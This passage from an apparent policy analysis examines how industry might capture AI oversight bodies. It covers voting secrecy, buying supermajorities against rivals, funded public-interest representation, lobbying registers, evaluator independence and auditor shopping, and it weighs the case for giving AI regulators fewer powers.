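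Secret votes can also lower a firm's ceiling price, because the firm cannot tell whether a committee member kept a bargain. In the earlier illustration, the firm would offer up to $60 million when a favour had a 20 per cent chance of being delivered and lasting. If secret voting cut that chance to 5 per cent, the ceiling would fall to $15 million. That is still far above the official's floor, so secrecy alone would not be enough when stakes are high. Secrecy would also block the cheap offers in Dal Bó's committee result, which depend on an outsider knowing whose vote was decisive.

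Public votes are more useful when voters can punish members for siding with industry, so legislators should vote openly. Secret voting may suit a technical panel that answers to no voters, and the panel could still publish its reasons and the total on each side. Secrecy fails if members can privately prove how they voted, or if the vote is unanimous, since the total then reveals every member's vote.

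### Rivals and supermajorities

A rival can make influence expensive without spending anything. In *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), Tim Groseclose and James Snyder studied a buyer who pays legislators first, knowing that a rival can respond with its own offers. They found that the buyer may save money by paying more members than it needs for a majority.

Suppose a firm needs three votes on a committee of five, the members have no strong views, and a rival would pay up to $1 million to stop the firm. If the firm pays only three members, the rival can win by winning over one of them, so the firm has to pay each of the three $1 million, or $3 million in total. If it pays all five, the rival has to win over three, so about $333,000 each is enough, or $1.67 million in total.

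| Votes needed out of five | Cheapest payment to each of the five members | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Three | $333,000 | $1.67 million |
| Four | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Five | $1 million | $5 million |

The rival pays nothing in any of these cases because the firm has already made responding too expensive. Without a rival, the firm could win for almost nothing. A lawful opponent would use staff and arguments instead of payments, but the logic is similar if the opponent's ability to respond forces the firm to persuade more people.

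Requiring more votes also makes a decision easier to block. If four of five members must agree, a firm that wants delay needs to win over only two. The best default when a vote fails therefore depends on the decision. A panel could require four votes to declare a model safe, so that a developer could not get approval by winning over three members. If it required four votes to declare a model dangerous, the developer could block that finding by winning over two.

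### Paying for opposition

Most people affected by AI policy individually have too little at stake to send an expert to a committee, but governments can pay someone to represent them. The EU already helps fund the consumer group ANEC and other public-interest bodies that take part in European standards work. Many American states pay consumer advocates to argue against electricity companies when regulators set prices.

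Funding ten part-time seats on a standards committee at €40,000 each would cost €400,000 a year. In the earlier example, industry spent $3 million a year on ten delegates to seek a lighter standard. If the people in the funded seats cut the delegates' added chance of success from 10 to 5 per cent, the average cost of winning a lighter standard would double from $30 million to $60 million. But they might still lack the developers' unpublished data. A government friendly to industry could also cut the funding or appoint people who never object.

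Opponents also need to know when to object. American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter, and the European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Lobbying firms' share prices fell after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, which suggests that investors expected stricter rules to hurt these firms, though the law did more than require disclosure. A similar register for AI evaluators could list every payment and meeting, every access request a developer refused, and every change a developer asked for in a report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit.

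A public register of officials' contacts costs little, but a developer that had made a bargain with an official could use it to check whether the official had avoided meeting a rival. Publishing contacts only after a decision would limit this. The register also has no effect if nobody reads it, so it works best alongside funded opponents who have a reason to read it.

### Lost expertise and shopping among overseers

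Strict independence rules can leave an overseer with nobody who understands the systems. If 200 people could test the most advanced models and half had worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year ban on former employees would cut the pool to 100. Even the best of those left might have little practical knowledge of how developers train their models. A narrower rule would bar people from judging their former employer but let them test its competitors' models, though they may still hold shares in that employer or hope to return to it.

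Financial rules also don't address shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues worry that many evaluators belong to the same social circles as developers' staff and hold similar views about which risks matter. They want evaluators to include people who know the schools, hospitals and workplaces where organisations use AI. That would reduce dependence on one group of experts, although an education specialist could not replace someone who knows how to test for biological-weapons risk.

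Adding overseers makes influence more expensive only if a developer has to satisfy all of them, because a developer that can choose among them can pick the most lenient. A developer could do the same across borders if a state accepts audits arranged under another state's weaker rules. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Assigning auditors at random would go further, because the developer would not choose its auditor.

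### The case for fewer powers

Some critics, including the R Street Institute, conclude that governments should give AI overseers less power, because industry will probably capture whatever power they have. *Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly for relying on general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and contracts, because special rules for a new technology tend to favour established firms and go out of date. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and prefers licensed private bodies.

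The bargaining frame used here supports this argument. The most a firm will pay depends on its stake, and an overseer with less power can grant only smaller favours. In the earlier illustration, reducing the stake also worked better than punishing officials. General law has a further advantage because many judges apply it to separate cases, and no single official can change it for a whole industry.

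However, a weak overseer may also prevent little harm. Suppose a strong overseer prevents $1 billion of harm a year when independent and nothing when captured, and industry captures it half the time. On average, it prevents $500 million a year. A weak overseer that nobody bothered to capture might prevent $100 million. The strong one would still be better unless, while captured, it also did more than $800 million of harm a year, for example by keeping out competitors. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the example shows that frequent capture alone does not justify weaker powers.

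Private oversight is even easier to influence when it is voluntary, because a developer can refuse access or change evaluators without persuading any official. The R Street Institute argues that private overseers would lose business if they stopped being credible, and cites credit-rating agencies as an example of how markets can provide such services. The record of those agencies, described earlier, counts against this argument.

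General law would leave large gaps too. Courts usually act after someone is harmed, and the victim may need evidence that only the developer has. A catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Legislators can also take cases away from the courts, so lobbying could weaken this protection. Ball's plan would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, and a federal draft bill from June 2026 would give licensed evaluators immunity for anything short of wilful misconduct.

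The case for withholding powers from an overseer is strongest for powers that let it exclude competitors. A licence to build advanced models would be very valuable to the firms that held one, and they would have good reason to influence who else could get it. A power to test models and publish the results would be much less useful to an established firm against its rivals. Developers would still want milder reports, but assigned evaluators, a compulsory levy and repeat tests could make such reports harder to get.
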